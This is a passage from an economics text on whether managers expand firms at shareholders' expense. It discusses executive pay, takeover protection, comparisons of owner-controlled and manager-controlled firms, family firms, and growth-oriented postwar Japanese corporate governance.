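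Hall and Liebman (1998), in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, objected that $3.25 per $1,000 of shareholder value sounds smaller than it is. At that rate, a 10% fall in the value of a $10 billion company costs its chief executive $3.25 million. In their 15 years of data on large companies, the typical chief executive's total pay, including gains on shares and options, was more than 50% higher when share-price performance was at the 70th percentile than when it was at the median. Frydman and Saks found that executives' wealth had depended on company performance for most of the period since the 1930s, and that the link strengthened considerably after the mid-1980s.

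This link means managers lose more from growth that destroys value, but stock options can still reward such growth. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and its holder usually receives no dividends. Suppose a company has $5 of spare cash per share and its shares trade at $100. If it pays the cash out, the price falls to about $95. If it spends the cash on a project worth $3, the price falls only to $98. Shareholders are $2 worse off than with the dividend, while the manager's options are worth more.

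The size of the grants also matters. Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005), in *The Growth of Executive Pay*, found that American executive pay rose far more between 1993 and 2003 than changes in size, performance and industry could explain under 1993 pay patterns. The matching model would predict part of that gap, because in it pay rises faster when all companies grow together. But if boards grant new options after a bad acquisition, the manager has little to fear from a lower share price.

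Some recent executive pay plans still reward size directly. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a plan that could give Elon Musk shares worth about $1 trillion. Its highest target is a total market value of $8.5 trillion, and its operating targets include delivering 20 million vehicles. A company can raise its market value by issuing shares to buy another company, so such a target can reward expansion as well as performance unless the contract adjusts for such deals.

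### Prestige, promotion and spare cash

Managers may want a larger company even if it pays them no more. Seo et al. note that acquisitions can bring chief executives more visibility, prominence and power. Earlier research they cite suggests these benefits appeal especially to chief executives who earn less than their peers and feel undervalued. However, prestige is hard to measure separately from pay because it may help a manager win a raise later.

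Growth also creates more opportunities for promotion. Suppose the bakery chain has 100 managers and 10 directors, each of whom stays for 20 years. Without growth, a director's job opens up once every two years. If the chain grows by 10% a year and adds directors at the same rate, it needs one new director a year in addition to these replacements, which triples the managers' chance of promotion. Middle managers who have no shares and no say over dividends may therefore still push for expansion.

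Overconfidence is another reason to expand. The economist Richard Roll argued in 1986 that some managers overpay for companies because they overestimate what they can do with them. But Devers, McNamara and colleagues found in *Do They Walk the Talk?* that chief executives tend to exercise options and sell shares after announcing an acquisition. Executives who were sure their deal would raise the share price would have a reason to wait, though some may sell because too much of their wealth depends on one company.

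Michael Jensen's 1986 article *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* argues that any of these motives should do the most damage when a company has a lot of free cash flow, which is the cash left after it has funded every project that earns at least its cost of capital. Managers who pay this cash out control fewer resources and may later have to ask investors for money. If they keep it, the only projects left to fund are ones that earn less than the cost of capital.

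Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. Oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s and brought in more cash than companies could profitably spend on drilling. The companies kept exploring heavily, and some bought businesses they knew little about, as Mobil did with the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores. Jensen proposed debt as the remedy, because managers can cut a dividend when they want the money for something else, but lenders can take the company to court if it misses an interest payment.

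This is hard to test because companies often have more cash when their prospects are good. Olivier Blanchard, Florencio López-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer avoided this problem in 1994 by studying 11 companies that had received large sums from lawsuits, which did not improve their investment opportunities. The managers tended to keep the money in the company and often spent it on acquisitions that turned out badly. Eleven companies are too few to show how common this is, but the pattern is what Jensen's argument predicts.

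### Do protected managers expand or relax?

In Marris's model, managers grow their companies faster when the threat of takeover weakens. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which allowed economists to test this prediction. Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever they operated, so Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan could compare factories in the same state whose owners had different legal protection.

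Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2003 article, *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, reports that companies protected from takeovers did not expand. They paid higher wages, especially to white-collar workers. They closed fewer old factories but opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the typical manager would rather avoid difficult decisions and conflict with employees than expand the company.

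This is a serious problem for a theory in which all managers want growth. Marris would expect profit to fall after a takeover threat recedes, but he would also expect firms to build more new factories, not fewer. The result also makes it risky to infer from low profits that managers prefer growth, which is a difficulty for studies that compare the profits of manager-controlled and owner-controlled firms.

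Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller narrowed the finding in 2010, when they found that the laws reduced profitability only in industries with weak competition. In 2016, Todd Gormley and David Matsa reported that protected managers did make more acquisitions that steadied their companies' income at shareholders' expense. These managers were expanding for safety, which Marris also counted among managers' motives.

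Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry questioned this comparison in 2018. Many companies already had strong defences against takeover from earlier laws, court decisions or their own rules, so a new law changed little for them. They showed that some published results based on these laws change once researchers account for these existing defences. The laws also affected companies of every age and industry, while Jensen expected empire building mainly in companies with plenty of cash and few good projects. An average across all protected companies could therefore fail to reveal that some managers did expand.

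## Do manager-controlled firms earn less and grow faster than owner-controlled ones?

If Marris was right, a firm run by its managers should grow faster than a similar firm run by its owners, and earn a lower profit rate. Cleasby adds that the manager-run firm should retain more of its profit and have a lower valuation ratio. Economists can check these predictions without knowing what any manager wants, but they first have to decide which firms managers control.

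### Deciding who controls a firm

Most researchers classify a firm as owner-controlled if one shareholder or a small group holds at least a chosen share of the votes, such as 20%, and as manager-controlled otherwise.

The choice of cut-off strongly affects how many firms count as owner-controlled. Holl (1984), in *The Separation Thesis and Capital Market Constraints*, used Sargant Florence's data to classify large British companies as they stood in 1951. When the cut-off for the combined holdings of the twenty largest shareholders was 20%, 63.9% of the companies were owner-controlled, and lowering it to 10% raised the figure to 88.5%.

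No single cut-off suits every company. Imperial Tobacco's twenty largest shareholders held 15.8% of the company and Lancashire Cotton's held 14.3%, so either cut-off would put the two companies in the same group. But four of Imperial Tobacco's directors were among its twenty largest shareholders, while none of Lancashire Cotton's were. Holl saw strong evidence that owners controlled Imperial Tobacco and that managers controlled Lancashire Cotton.

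Control also depends on who holds the other shares. Someone with 15% of the votes would win most elections against thousands of small shareholders, but not against a rival with 40%. Cubbin and Leech, in *On the size of a Controlling Share-holding*, were not surprised that studies of ownership and control disagreed, since the studies used different samples and variables and very different definitions of control.

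Missing information also causes errors in classifying firms. According to Holl, Larner relied heavily on the statements that companies send to shareholders before annual meetings, which often leave out large family holdings. Burch later searched business magazines and newspapers and found many family holdings that Larner had missed. If a study counts some owner-controlled firms as manager-controlled, the two groups will look more alike than they are.

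### What the early comparisons found

Monsen, Chiu and Cooley's *The Effect of Separation of Ownership and Control* (1968) compared 72 large American companies. Kamerschen published a similar study the same year, and Larner followed in 1970. In Britain, Radice's *Control Type, Profitability and Growth in Large Firms* (1970) and a study by Holl compared growth as well as profit.

| Study | Companies and period | Profit under owner control | Growth under owner control |
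|---|---|---|---|
| Monsen and colleagues | 72 American, 1952–63 | Higher | Not compared |
| Kamerschen | 47 American, from the top 200 of 1963 | Higher, but disputed | Not compared |
| Larner | Up to 187 American, 1956–62 | Higher, on weaker evidence | Not compared |
| Radice | 89 British, 1957–67 | Higher | Faster |
| Holl | 183 British, 1948–60 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Kamerschen concluded that the difference in profit could be due to chance. Holl counts the same result as significant because the theory predicts which group should earn more, and a test for a difference in that direction alone requires less evidence.

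None of these studies found clearly faster growth in manager-controlled firms after allowing for industry. Radice found that owner-controlled firms grew faster, as did John Child in a study of 82 British companies in the 1960s.

Holl found that 127 manager-controlled companies grew significantly faster and had significantly steadier profits, in the statistical sense, than 56 owner-controlled ones. When Holl matched each owner-controlled company with a manager-controlled one from the same industry, neither difference remained significant. Part of the original gap in growth probably came from differences in industry, though the matched comparison also used fewer companies.

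Finally, Holl picked the 20 companies that owners most clearly controlled and matched them with 20 clearly manager-controlled ones. The 20 largest shareholders held 65% of the votes in the typical owner-controlled company and 11% in the typical manager-controlled one. The owner-controlled companies grew slightly faster, but the difference was again small enough to be due to chance.

A study this small could easily miss a real effect. Suppose managers prefer 6% growth and owners prefer 4%, as they might at the bakery chain. If growth rates within each group have a standard deviation of five percentage points, comparing 20 companies of each type would detect the two-point difference only about one time in four.

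Holl also surveyed other economists' studies published by the early 1980s. Of the 22 that tested for a difference in profit, 11 found that owner-controlled firms earned more, nine found no significant difference and two found that manager-controlled firms earned more. If we ignore statistical significance, owner-controlled firms earned more on average in 12 of 13 American studies and five of seven European ones. Owner-controlled firms grew faster in three studies and more slowly in three.

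Agreement among 12 of the 13 American studies would be very unlikely if control made no difference and the studies were independent. But five of the 13 used a sample of companies that Palmer had compiled, so they partly repeated one another.

The difference in profit was clearest where competition was weak. Palmer found that owner-controlled firms earned more only among firms with substantial monopoly power, and Bothwell found the same in industries that new firms could not easily enter. This fits Giroud and Mueller's later finding that takeover protection reduced profit only in industries with weak competition. But managers who avoid hard work would also reduce their firms' profit where competition is weak, so lower profit alone doesn't show that managers were expanding their firms too much.

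Evidence on retained profit is mixed too. Oliver Williamson reported in 1964 that manager-controlled companies retained more of their profit, as Marris would expect. McEachern found the reverse in 96 American chemical, drug and oil-refining companies between 1964 and 1973. Tax may explain McEachern's result, since owners who pay high income tax may prefer a rising share price to dividends.

### Why good firms hide the cost of growth

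A comparison between firms can miss the cost of growth if the firms differ in quality. Suppose a founder runs a bakery chain whose profit rate is four percentage points lower than that of the chain in the Marris example at every growth rate. The founder maximizes the chain's value by growing it about 0.7% a year and earns a profit rate of about 11%. The managers of the chain in the Marris example grow it 7% a year and earn 11.2%. Their chain grows faster and earns slightly more, although it is worth $23 million less than it would be at its value-maximizing growth rate.

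Growth and profit can therefore rise together across firms even if each firm would earn less by growing faster. *The Growth–Profit Nexus* (Cowling, 2004) found that they moved together in independent, unlisted British firms between 1991 and 1993, with no sign of Marris's trade-off in the short run. The typical firm in this sample had few shareholders and a high degree of owner control.

Growth and profit also affect each other. Faster growth eventually lowers the profit rate in Marris's model, but a higher profit rate funds faster growth. Plotting one against the other mixes these two effects. In 1986, Cubbin and Leech tested the model with simultaneous equations, which estimate both relationships together.

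This method can separate the effects only if something changes one relationship without directly changing the other. For example, a new tax on dividends might lead a bakery chain to retain more profit without changing how many people want its bread. Such changes are hard to find because a company's managers often change its financing and its marketing at the same time.

### Owners choose how much control to keep

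Demsetz and Lehn (1985), in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, raised a different objection to the comparisons. Owners choose how widely to spread a company's shares. A founder who sells most of them knows that thousands of small shareholders will supervise the managers less closely. The founder may sell anyway, because a large company needs more money than one family can safely put into it. If owners make this trade-off well, companies with concentrated ownership should be no more profitable than the rest.

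Demsetz and Lehn examined 511 large American companies. The five largest shareholders held 25% of the shares on average, with a range of 1% to 87%. Ownership was more concentrated in companies with unstable returns, where shareholders find it harder to tell bad management from bad luck and so gain more from close supervision. It was less concentrated in larger companies, and in utilities and financial companies, where regulators already do some of the supervising. Together with a measure for media companies, these factors explained about a third of the variation in ownership concentration.

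They then compared ownership with accounting profit from 1976 to 1980 and found no significant relationship. However, their main estimate is too imprecise to rule out a profit rate about five percentage points higher when the five largest shareholders hold 50% of a company instead of 10%. They did not test whether ownership affected growth.

Their argument applies better to a founder's sale of shares than to the decades that follow. Once a company has thousands of small shareholders, they cannot easily reverse the founder's choice, because shareholder revolts and takeovers are expensive. The theory is also consistent with managers preferring growth. Investors who expect such managers to expand the company too far will pay less for the shares, so the founder will bear the cost when selling.

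The choice of ownership can also make managers appear to put growth ahead of shareholders' interests when they don't. A founder whose whole fortune is in one bakery chain might require a 12% return because of the risk, while shareholders with many investments require only 10%. Under the profit formula from the Marris example, the founder would choose growth of about 1.7% and earn a profit rate of 14.8%. Managers who served the diversified shareholders perfectly would choose 4% growth and earn 13.8%. The manager-run chain would grow faster and earn less, as Marris predicted, but neither chain would be growing too fast for its owners.

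Owners don't always maximize value themselves. Demsetz and Lehn describe three companies whose share prices rose by 22% to 42% shortly after the deaths of their dominant owners. One was Disney, where Walt Disney had kept a large library of films off television. Investors apparently thought these owners' personal preferences had been holding the share prices down. Three examples chosen after the fact cannot show how common this is, but they are a reason not to assume that every owner-controlled firm maximizes value.

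### Did managers waste the profit they retained?

Economists can also test for excessive growth without classifying firms by who controls them. If managers expand too far, the profit they retain should earn less than shareholders could earn by investing it elsewhere.

In 1970, Baumol, Heim, Malkiel and Quandt estimated that large companies earned only 3.0% to 4.6% on the cash they reinvested. The companies earned significantly more on money raised through new debt and equity, and shareholders could have earned 13% to 18% in the stock market over the same period. This suggested that managers spent money carelessly when they didn't have to ask investors for it. Other economists soon challenged the estimates, and later studies had conflicting results.

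If the estimates were right, managers wasted much of the money they reinvested. A dollar that earns 4% a year forever is worth only 40 cents to investors who require 10%. Anyone who took over such a company and paid out its cash instead of reinvesting it would gain 60 cents on each dollar, so either takeovers must have been very difficult or the estimates were too low.

Baumol and colleagues compared how much companies invested in one period with how their profits changed later. Dennis Mueller, in *Rates of return on corporate investment*, notes two objections to this method. Accounting profit can differ from economic profit, and the researcher has to choose somewhat arbitrarily how long an investment takes to pay off.

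The method can also understate returns when companies have to invest just to keep their existing profits. Suppose the bakery chain reinvests $6 million and its yearly profit rises by $200,000. The return appears to be 3.3%. But if old ovens and shabby shops would otherwise have reduced profit by $400,000, the investment added $600,000 a year, a return of 10%.

Companies that sell new shares often have more good projects than they can pay for themselves, which could also explain why investments funded by new equity earn more than those funded by retained cash. Their investments would earn more even if outside investors did nothing to discipline their managers.

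Mueller used stock market values to avoid the problems with accounting profit and timing. The method starts with a company's market value, subtracts the value its existing assets lose in a year, and treats the rest of the change as the result of new investment:

value added by investment = value at end of year − value at start × (1 − depreciation rate)

Dividing the market value an investment adds by the amount invested gives a ratio, c. If c is 1, a dollar of investment adds a dollar of market value, so the investment earns the return investors require. If c is less than 1, shareholders would have been better off with the cash.

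Suppose the bakery chain is worth $100 million at the start of a year, invests $12 million and is worth $99 million at the end. Mueller assumes that a company's existing value depreciates by 10% a year, so the chain would have been worth only $90 million without the investment. The $12 million has therefore added $9 million, and c is 0.75. But c depends heavily on the assumed depreciation rate. It would be 0.5 at 7% and 1 at 13%.

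Stock prices also move for reasons unrelated to investment. The method spreads the calculation over many years so that investors' mistakes roughly cancel out. This works less well if a fall in the whole market makes every company's investments look bad at once.

Mueller found that returns for 699 large companies from 1970 to 1988 were consistent with the criticism that American managers had invested badly. Critics accused managers not only of excessive growth but also of avoiding risky projects with distant rewards, which would mean too little investment of some kinds. In *Long-Run Profit Maximization*, Hiller (1978) compared the return on additional investment with the cost of capital for each company in each year, and found substantial and prolonged overinvestment by large American industrial companies. This supports the growth theory more directly.

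### Why age might matter more than ownership

In Dennis Mueller's 1972 life-cycle theory, managers and shareholders come to disagree about growth only as a firm matures, which suggests looking for this overinvestment in mature firms.

Suppose a bakery company can spend $10 million on shops that would earn 20%, another $10 million on shops that would earn 12%, and a third $10 million on shops that would earn 8%. Its investors require 10%. When the company is young and has $5 million of cash, it can pay for only half of the best shops, so managers and shareholders agree that it should keep every dollar and seek more funding. When it is mature and has $30 million of cash, shareholders want it to spend only the first $20 million. Managers who prefer growth also spend the last $10 million, on shops worth only $8 million.

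Even then, the company earns an average of 13.3% on the $30 million, which is why Hiller's focus on additional investment matters.

This theory could explain why studies that compare all manager-controlled firms with all owner-controlled ones find so little difference. Managers of young firms have no excess cash to waste, so including these firms in the sample dilutes any difference among the mature ones. It would also explain the higher returns on new equity, because young firms are more likely to need new equity. But an outsider can't easily tell a mature firm from one whose managers have run out of good ideas, so the theory needs a measure of maturity other than low returns.

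### Family firms and the price of keeping control

More recent research mostly compares family firms with non-family firms. In *Control Motivations and Firm Growth*, Corvino, Ellul and Piccolo studied private companies founded from 2003 onward in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, using data up to 2020. They matched 10,717 family firms with the same number of non-family firms of similar size and age in the same country and industry. The family firms grew more slowly, earned more on their assets and had fewer years with operating losses.

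Few of the non-family firms could have been managerial firms in Marris's sense, even though this looks like the difference he predicted. Before the matching, their largest shareholder held 82% of the shares on average. Corvino and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the families. Founders who want to keep control avoid selling new shares, and they can't replace all of that money by borrowing because heavy debt makes bankruptcy more likely.

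To measure this effect, Corvino and colleagues built a model in which founders value control for its own sake. They estimated that the typical founder values control at about 11% of the firm's equity value, and that reluctance to share it explains 66% of the difference in growth. Without this reluctance, the typical family firm would raise 72% more capital. These figures depend on the model's simplifying assumption that each founder raises money only once.

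Other evidence supports this explanation. Mueller, an economist at the London School of Economics and not the Mueller of the life-cycle theory, studied 5,601 private British companies. For each one, she calculated how much less likely its largest owner would be to win a vote if the company issued new shares. Companies whose largest owners stood to lose more control grew more slowly, borrowed more and issued less new equity.

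*Do tenure-based voting rights help mitigate the family firm* (Imperatore and Pope, 2024) studied listed Italian family firms that gave long-term shareholders extra votes. Investment rose afterwards in firms where the family's control had been fragile. The extra votes may not have caused the whole increase, because families that already planned to invest may have been more likely to adopt them.

Caution about risk may also hold family owners back. Pagano (2025) argues that they, like the founder who required a 12% return, can be too cautious because so much of their wealth is in one company. Pagano cites a 2025 study by Andreessen and colleagues in which firms took fewer risks after an outside event reduced a minority shareholder's stake.

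*Under which circumstances do family SMEs achieve high growth* (2022) followed 39,631 small and medium-sized European companies over 13 years. Family firms were less likely than other firms to achieve high growth, especially when a family member was chief executive. Among family firms, however, high growth was more likely when the family owned a larger share.

Among listed companies, family firms may even grow faster. *Why publicly listed family-controlled firms grow faster* (IMD, 2021) reports research by Miroshnychenko, De Massis and colleagues in which family firms grew 2% more on average than other firms. Barontini found that founder-controlled companies in Continental Europe had higher market valuations and better operating performance, while companies controlled by a founder's descendants were no worse than average. Families that list a company have already accepted outside shareholders,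 so they may be less afraid of losing control than families that stay private. Founders' companies also tend to be younger, and the life-cycle theory would predict faster and more profitable growth from their age alone.

In 2015, John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist reported that listed American companies invested less than similar private ones and responded less to new opportunities. If managers preferred growth, we would expect the opposite, because listed companies usually have more scattered shareholders. The researchers thought the most likely reason for the lower investment was that managers of listed companies worry too much about short-term results. Some of these managers may still overinvest, but the average listed company in the data did not.

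Large manager-controlled companies do not consistently grow faster or slower than large owner-controlled ones. Among private firms, family-controlled ones usually grow more slowly, and the best explanation is that families give up growth to keep control. Economists who treat these family firms as value maximizers will therefore overestimate how much other firms expand for their managers' benefit.

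## Were postwar Japanese companies run for growth, and what did it bring them?

American and British studies compare manager-controlled and owner-controlled firms that face the same investors and takeover laws. Postwar Japan offers a different test, because most of its large companies were free of shareholder control at the same time. If managers prefer growth when shareholders cannot control them, Japanese companies should have grown faster and earned less than American ones.

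### How managers escaped their shareholders

In 1949, individuals owned about 70% of the shares in Japanese companies, as the economist Alan Blinder recounts in The American Prospect (1992). The American occupation had broken up the zaibatsu, the prewar business empires, and banned holding companies. Companies that wanted to stay connected bought shares in one another instead. After 1964, when Japan opened its capital market, they also had reason to do so because managers feared takeovers by American companies.

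Small cross-shareholdings can add up to control. Iwai (2007), in *What Will Become of the (Japanese) Corporation?*, imagines twelve companies that each own 5% of each of the others. Together, the other eleven hold 55% of any one company, so they can outvote its other shareholders. In the Sumitomo group in 1993, other core members held 19.3% of Sumitomo Bank and 48.2% of the plastics maker Sumitomo Bakelite.

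In Iwai's example, outside shareholders own only 45% of each company's shares but have a claim on the full value of the group's businesses, because the companies own the other 55% of each other's shares. Cross-shareholdings therefore take away outsiders' majority of the votes but not their financial stake, which is the separation of ownership and control that Berle and Means described.

Iwai puts cross-shareholdings at 32.9% of all shares in listed companies in 1990. Blinder uses a wider definition that covers every shareholder doing business with the company, and estimates that these shareholders locked up about 75% of a typical large company's stock. Hostile takeovers were almost unknown. Gibson (1998) writes in *"Big Bang" Deregulation and Japanese Corporate Governance* that even friendly deals were rare. Mergers averaged 0.4% of national income a year in Japan between 1994 and 1996, compared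 with 6.1% in the United States.

Managers still had to satisfy their main bank, which lent to the company, usually held some of its shares and could intervene if it got into trouble. But Gibson cites research by Morck and Nakamura, who concluded that banks paid more attention to whether a company had enough cash than to how profitable it was. The bakery chain in the Marris example is worth 38% less than it could be when it grows at 8%, which would attract a raider. But it still earns 10% on its capital, so a bank that had lent it a modest sum would have little to worry about.

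Managers could still lose their jobs for poor results. Steven Kaplan found that top executives at the largest Japanese companies were about as likely as American ones to leave after bad performance. Their departures depended more on poor earnings and less on the share price than those of American executives did.

### Why promotion from within favours expansion

Large Japanese companies hired most of their core staff straight from school or university and kept them until about age 60. Pay rose with length of service, and leading companies rarely hired each other's employees. The system excluded temporary workers and most women. It was also fairly new. Employers could fire workers at will before the war, and strikes were common in the early 1950s. In 1955, business and government founded the Japan Productivity Center, which promoted job security to win unions' support for new technology.

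When employees cannot easily move to a better job elsewhere, their careers depend on how many senior posts their own company creates. Suppose a company hires a new class every year and everyone stays for 40 years. If each class is 5% larger than the last, about 27% of the staff have worked there for more than 20 years. If 27% of the company's posts are in management, it can promote all of them. If growth stops for good, half the staff will eventually have more than 20 years' service, and the same share of management posts will be enough for just over half of them.

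Growth also keeps the average wage down. If pay doubles after 20 years, the average wage in the company that has stopped growing will eventually be 18% higher than in the one that grows by 5% a year. This would also benefit a firm run only to maximize its market value, although part of the saving is pay postponed until its young employees get older.

Top executives had risen through the same system. Japanese boards had few outside directors, and Blinder notes that most executives had once been union members. They earned far less than American executives and rarely had stock options. Many also relied on the company to find them another job when they retired, so they wanted it to keep prospering after they left.

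Blinder concluded that large Japanese companies maximized the long-run well-being of their core employees. This aim overlaps with maximizing growth but differs from it, because employees can also take a company's surplus as higher wages or better housing. Gibson cites a study by Kubo, which found that managers' pay depended on company profit and their employees' average wage, but not on shareholders' returns.

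### What executives said they wanted

Around 1980, Tadao Kagono, Ikujiro Nonaka and their co-authors asked executives at 227 American and 291 Japanese companies to rank their three most important goals. A goal received three points for first place, two for second and one for third. In 1988, the business association Keizai Doyukai asked 73 American and 724 Japanese companies a similar question. Iwai reports the share of companies that put each goal in their top three.

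| Goal | US score, Kagono | Japan score, Kagono | US, 1988 | Japan, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on investment | 2.43 | 1.24 | 78.1% | 35.6% |
| Gains for shareholders | 1.14 | 0.02 | 63.0% | 2.7% |
| Market share | 0.73 | 1.43 | 53.4% | 50.6% |
| New products | 0.21 | 1.06 | 11.0% | 60.8% |

Japanese executives almost never chose the share price in either survey. The surveys give weaker support to their reputation for pursuing market share. They ranked it first in Kagono's survey, but in the 1988 survey American executives chose it slightly more often. Both surveys show Japanese interest in new products, which fits Marris's theory better because the firm in his theory has to diversify to keep growing. Japanese executives did not ignore profit, since return on investment came second in Kagono's survey and third in 1988.

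Fortune's *How a ‘halfway-pendulum’ approach to stakeholder capitalism helped Japan’s stock market reverse* (2024) describes a mid-1990s survey by Yoshimori in which executives had to choose between maintaining the dividend and keeping a large number of employees. Most Americans chose the dividend, while almost all the Japanese chose the employees. This is good evidence that shareholders came second in Japan, but a manager who refuses to shrink a company may not want to expand it either.

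American managers may also have been less devoted to shareholders than they sounded. *Corporate Wealth Maximization, Takeovers, and The Market for Corporate Control* (Stonehill and Dullum, 1990) describes research by Gordon Donaldson and Jay Lorsch on 12 large American industrial companies, none of which had a specific goal for its share price. Their managers wanted the company to survive, to grow and to depend as little as possible on outside investors. Stonehill and Dullum thought this also described companies in Japan and most of continental Europe. If so, Japanese managers wanted much the same things as managers elsewhere but faced fewer obstacles.

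### Two accounts of the growth motive

In their 1985 book *Kaisha*, the consultants James Abegglen and George Stalk made the best-known case that Japanese companies had a bias toward growth. They argued that a company that grows faster than its rivals gains experience and volume, which lower its costs, so it can cut prices or invest more and grow faster still. When Yamaha tried to overtake Honda in motorcycles in the early 1980s, Honda introduced or replaced 113 models in 18 months while Yamaha managed 37, and Yamaha gave up.

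This account could be true even if managers never sacrificed the company's value. If a lead in market share lowers costs for years, an owner who cared only about money would also fight for it.

Odagiri's *Takeovers and managerial choice* (1981), by contrast, builds on Marris's theory. As in Marris's model, managers either grow the firm as fast as survival allows or weigh growth against the chance of survival. Cross-shareholdings make takeovers less likely, so managers with the same preferences would choose faster growth in Japan than in the United States.

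Odagiri later emphasized, in *Growth through Competition, Competition through Growth*, that Japanese companies grew by investing internally instead of buying other companies. This fits the promotion motive, because a new factory creates posts for the company's own staff, while an acquired company comes with managers who already fill its posts. By contrast, Harford and Li found that American boards rewarded chief executives for acquisitions but not for new plants.

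### Faster growth, lower profit

According to Porter and Sakakibara's *Competition in Japan* (2004), Japan's economy grew by 6.5% a year from 1955 to 1990, and its share of world exports rose from 2.9% in 1960 to 9.8% in 1985. But listed Japanese manufacturers consistently had a lower return on equity (yearly profit divided by the owners' capital) than American ones from 1980 to 1995, according to figures cited in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Success as the Source of Failure?*. In 1995, it was 4.5% in Japan and 16.5% in the United States.

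Differences in accounting probably do not explain the gap. Japanese rules understated profit, but they also let companies record land at what it had cost decades earlier. That made the owners' capital look smaller and the return on it higher.

Marris would predict fast growth with low profit, but competition could also produce that combination. The MIT Sloan Management Review article describes four to eight companies competing for position in almost every Japanese industry, including mature ones such as steel. Odagiri found that 87% of the manufacturers on the Tokyo Stock Exchange in 1964 had survived to 1982, far more than in Britain or the United States. Companies that refuse to leave a crowded industry hold down profits for every company in it, including any that maximize value.

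Comparisons within Japan are less favourable to the growth theory. *On the costs of a bank-centered financial system* (Weinstein and Yafeh, 1998) found that companies with close ties to a main bank could get more capital when other sources were limited, but were no more profitable and grew no faster. They also paid more for their capital than other companies. Weinstein and Yafeh concluded that the banks kept most of the benefit of the relationship and discouraged risky but profitable projects. A lender has reason to discourage such projects because it loses money if they fail but earns only its interest if they are a great success.

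Low profit at these companies may therefore have come partly from expensive loans and missed opportunities rather than excessive expansion. This is a serious problem for the claim that main banks contributed to Japan's fast growth. It matters less for Odagiri's theory, because companies without close bank ties also had friendly shareholders to protect them from takeover. Weinstein and Yafeh's comparison therefore isolates the effect of bank ties and can't show how freedom from shareholder pressure affected companies.

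### Was expansion simply the best investment?

A company that maximizes its value will also expand quickly if its markets are growing and its investors accept a low return. In the Marris example, when the return investors required fell from 10% to 9%, the best growth rate for shareholders rose from about 4% to about 7%. A small difference in the cost of capital could therefore make a Japanese company look much more interested in growth than an American one.

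Japanese shareholders earned lower returns than American ones. Gibson calculates that shares returned 7.3% a year in Japan and 16.3% in the United States between 1980 and the late 1990s. If the comparison stops in 1994, before the steepest rise in American share prices, the figures are 9.8% and 13.5%. Subtracting each country's risk-free interest rate narrows the gap but does not eliminate it.

Gibson blames the low returns on managers who neglected their shareholders, but notes that other economists had taken low returns as a sign that Japanese companies enjoyed cheap capital. Share returns alone cannot show which explanation is right. Investors who expect managers to waste money pay less for the shares and can still earn a normal return, and returns can be poor because investors paid too much.

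The cheap-capital explanation is weaker for the years of fastest growth. Meerschwam (1991), in *The Japanese Financial System and the Cost of Capital*, argues that Japan rationed capital between 1945 and 1974, and that its price played only a secondary role. A company that can borrow at 6% when others would pay 10% gains from any project that earns more than 6%, so it should borrow as much as it can. Its expansion may benefit its shareholders even if the money would have earned more elsewhere. But this applies only to companies that received cheap loans, and Weinstein and Yafeh's results suggest that main banks did not lend cheaply to their closest clients.

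Both explanations fit most of the evidence from before 1990. They differ on whether companies would pay out spare cash or keep spending it on expansion once their markets stopped growing.

### When growth slowed

Japanese share and property prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and the economy stagnated. Companies did not pay out their spare cash to shareholders. *Is Japan Really a "Buy"?* (2017) cites Rajan and Zingales, who found that Japanese companies held substantially more cash in the early 1990s than companies in the other G7 countries.

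Gibson draws on Carl Kester, who thought success had made managers' lack of interest in profit more costly. During the years of high growth, companies needed so much outside money that their investors could restrain them. That restraint weakened once the companies had more cash than their operations required. Many large companies also replaced bank loans with bonds, which reduced their main banks' influence. This resembles Jensen's argument about American oil companies, except that the oil companies spent much of their surplus on drilling and acquisitions.

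The cash that Japanese companies hoarded is hard to reconcile with a pure growth theory, because managers who wanted only to expand would have spent it. Hoarding makes more sense if managers valued security, and Japanese managers had thousands of permanent employees to protect. Odagiri's version of the theory, in which managers weigh growth against survival, can accommodate the hoarding, but it then predicts growth only when opportunities are good.

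Shareholders had few ways to object. Over the next two decades, the market value of many Japanese companies fell below the book value of their assets, giving them a valuation ratio below 1. In Marris's model, that would invite a takeover, but friendly shareholders were still an obstacle.

Some banks also kept failing companies alive. In a 2008 article, Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap looked for companies that paid less interest than even the safest borrowers would have paid, a sign that banks were subsidizing them. By this measure, more than a quarter of listed companies outside finance were "zombies" in the late 1990s, compared with between 5% and 15% before 1993. Banks had a reason to keep lending, because a bankruptcy would have forced them to admit a loss. The survival of so many companies, once seen as a strength of the Japanese system, now held back healthy companies,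 which invested less and created fewer jobs in industries with more zombies.

Not every bank client received such favours. McGuire's *Bank ties and firm performance in Japan* found that companies with strong bank ties were still less profitable and paid more interest through fiscal 2004. Banks may have charged sound clients more while subsidizing those that could not pay.

### Shareholders regain influence

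After a banking crisis in 1997, Japanese banks sold many of their shares in other companies, and foreign investors bought more. Foreigners held about 5% of listed Japanese shares by value in 1990 and almost a third by March 2025. *Is Japan Really a “Buy”?* found that companies have held less cash and paid out more to shareholders since 2000, and that performance improved at companies that reformed their governance. Better-run companies may also have been more willing to reform.

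The Ito Review, a report from Japan's economy ministry (METI, 2014), criticized "double standard" management, in which companies announced one set of goals to investors and pursued another. It also questioned the belief that Japanese managers took a long view, since many chief executives served a fixed term of four to six years regardless of results. The review urged companies to aim for a return on equity of at least 8%.

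Return on equity is profit per yen of sales, times sales per yen of assets, times assets per yen of owners' capital. A company with a 4% profit margin, sales equal to its assets, and assets worth 2.5 times the owners' capital earns a 10% return. According to METI's summary of the review (2014), Japanese companies differed little from American and European ones in the last two factors. Their returns were low mainly because their profit margins were low. Idle cash would have meant low sales per yen of assets, so it cannot be the main cause. Low margins fit better with companies that stay in crowded industries and cut prices to keep their market share.

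Japan issued a code for investors in February 2014, before the review, and added one for companies in 2015. Miyajima and Saito (2019) describe how the reforms discouraged shareholdings that served business relationships and encouraged companies to take more risk. Reformers had become less worried about excessive expansion and thought many Japanese companies were too cautious.

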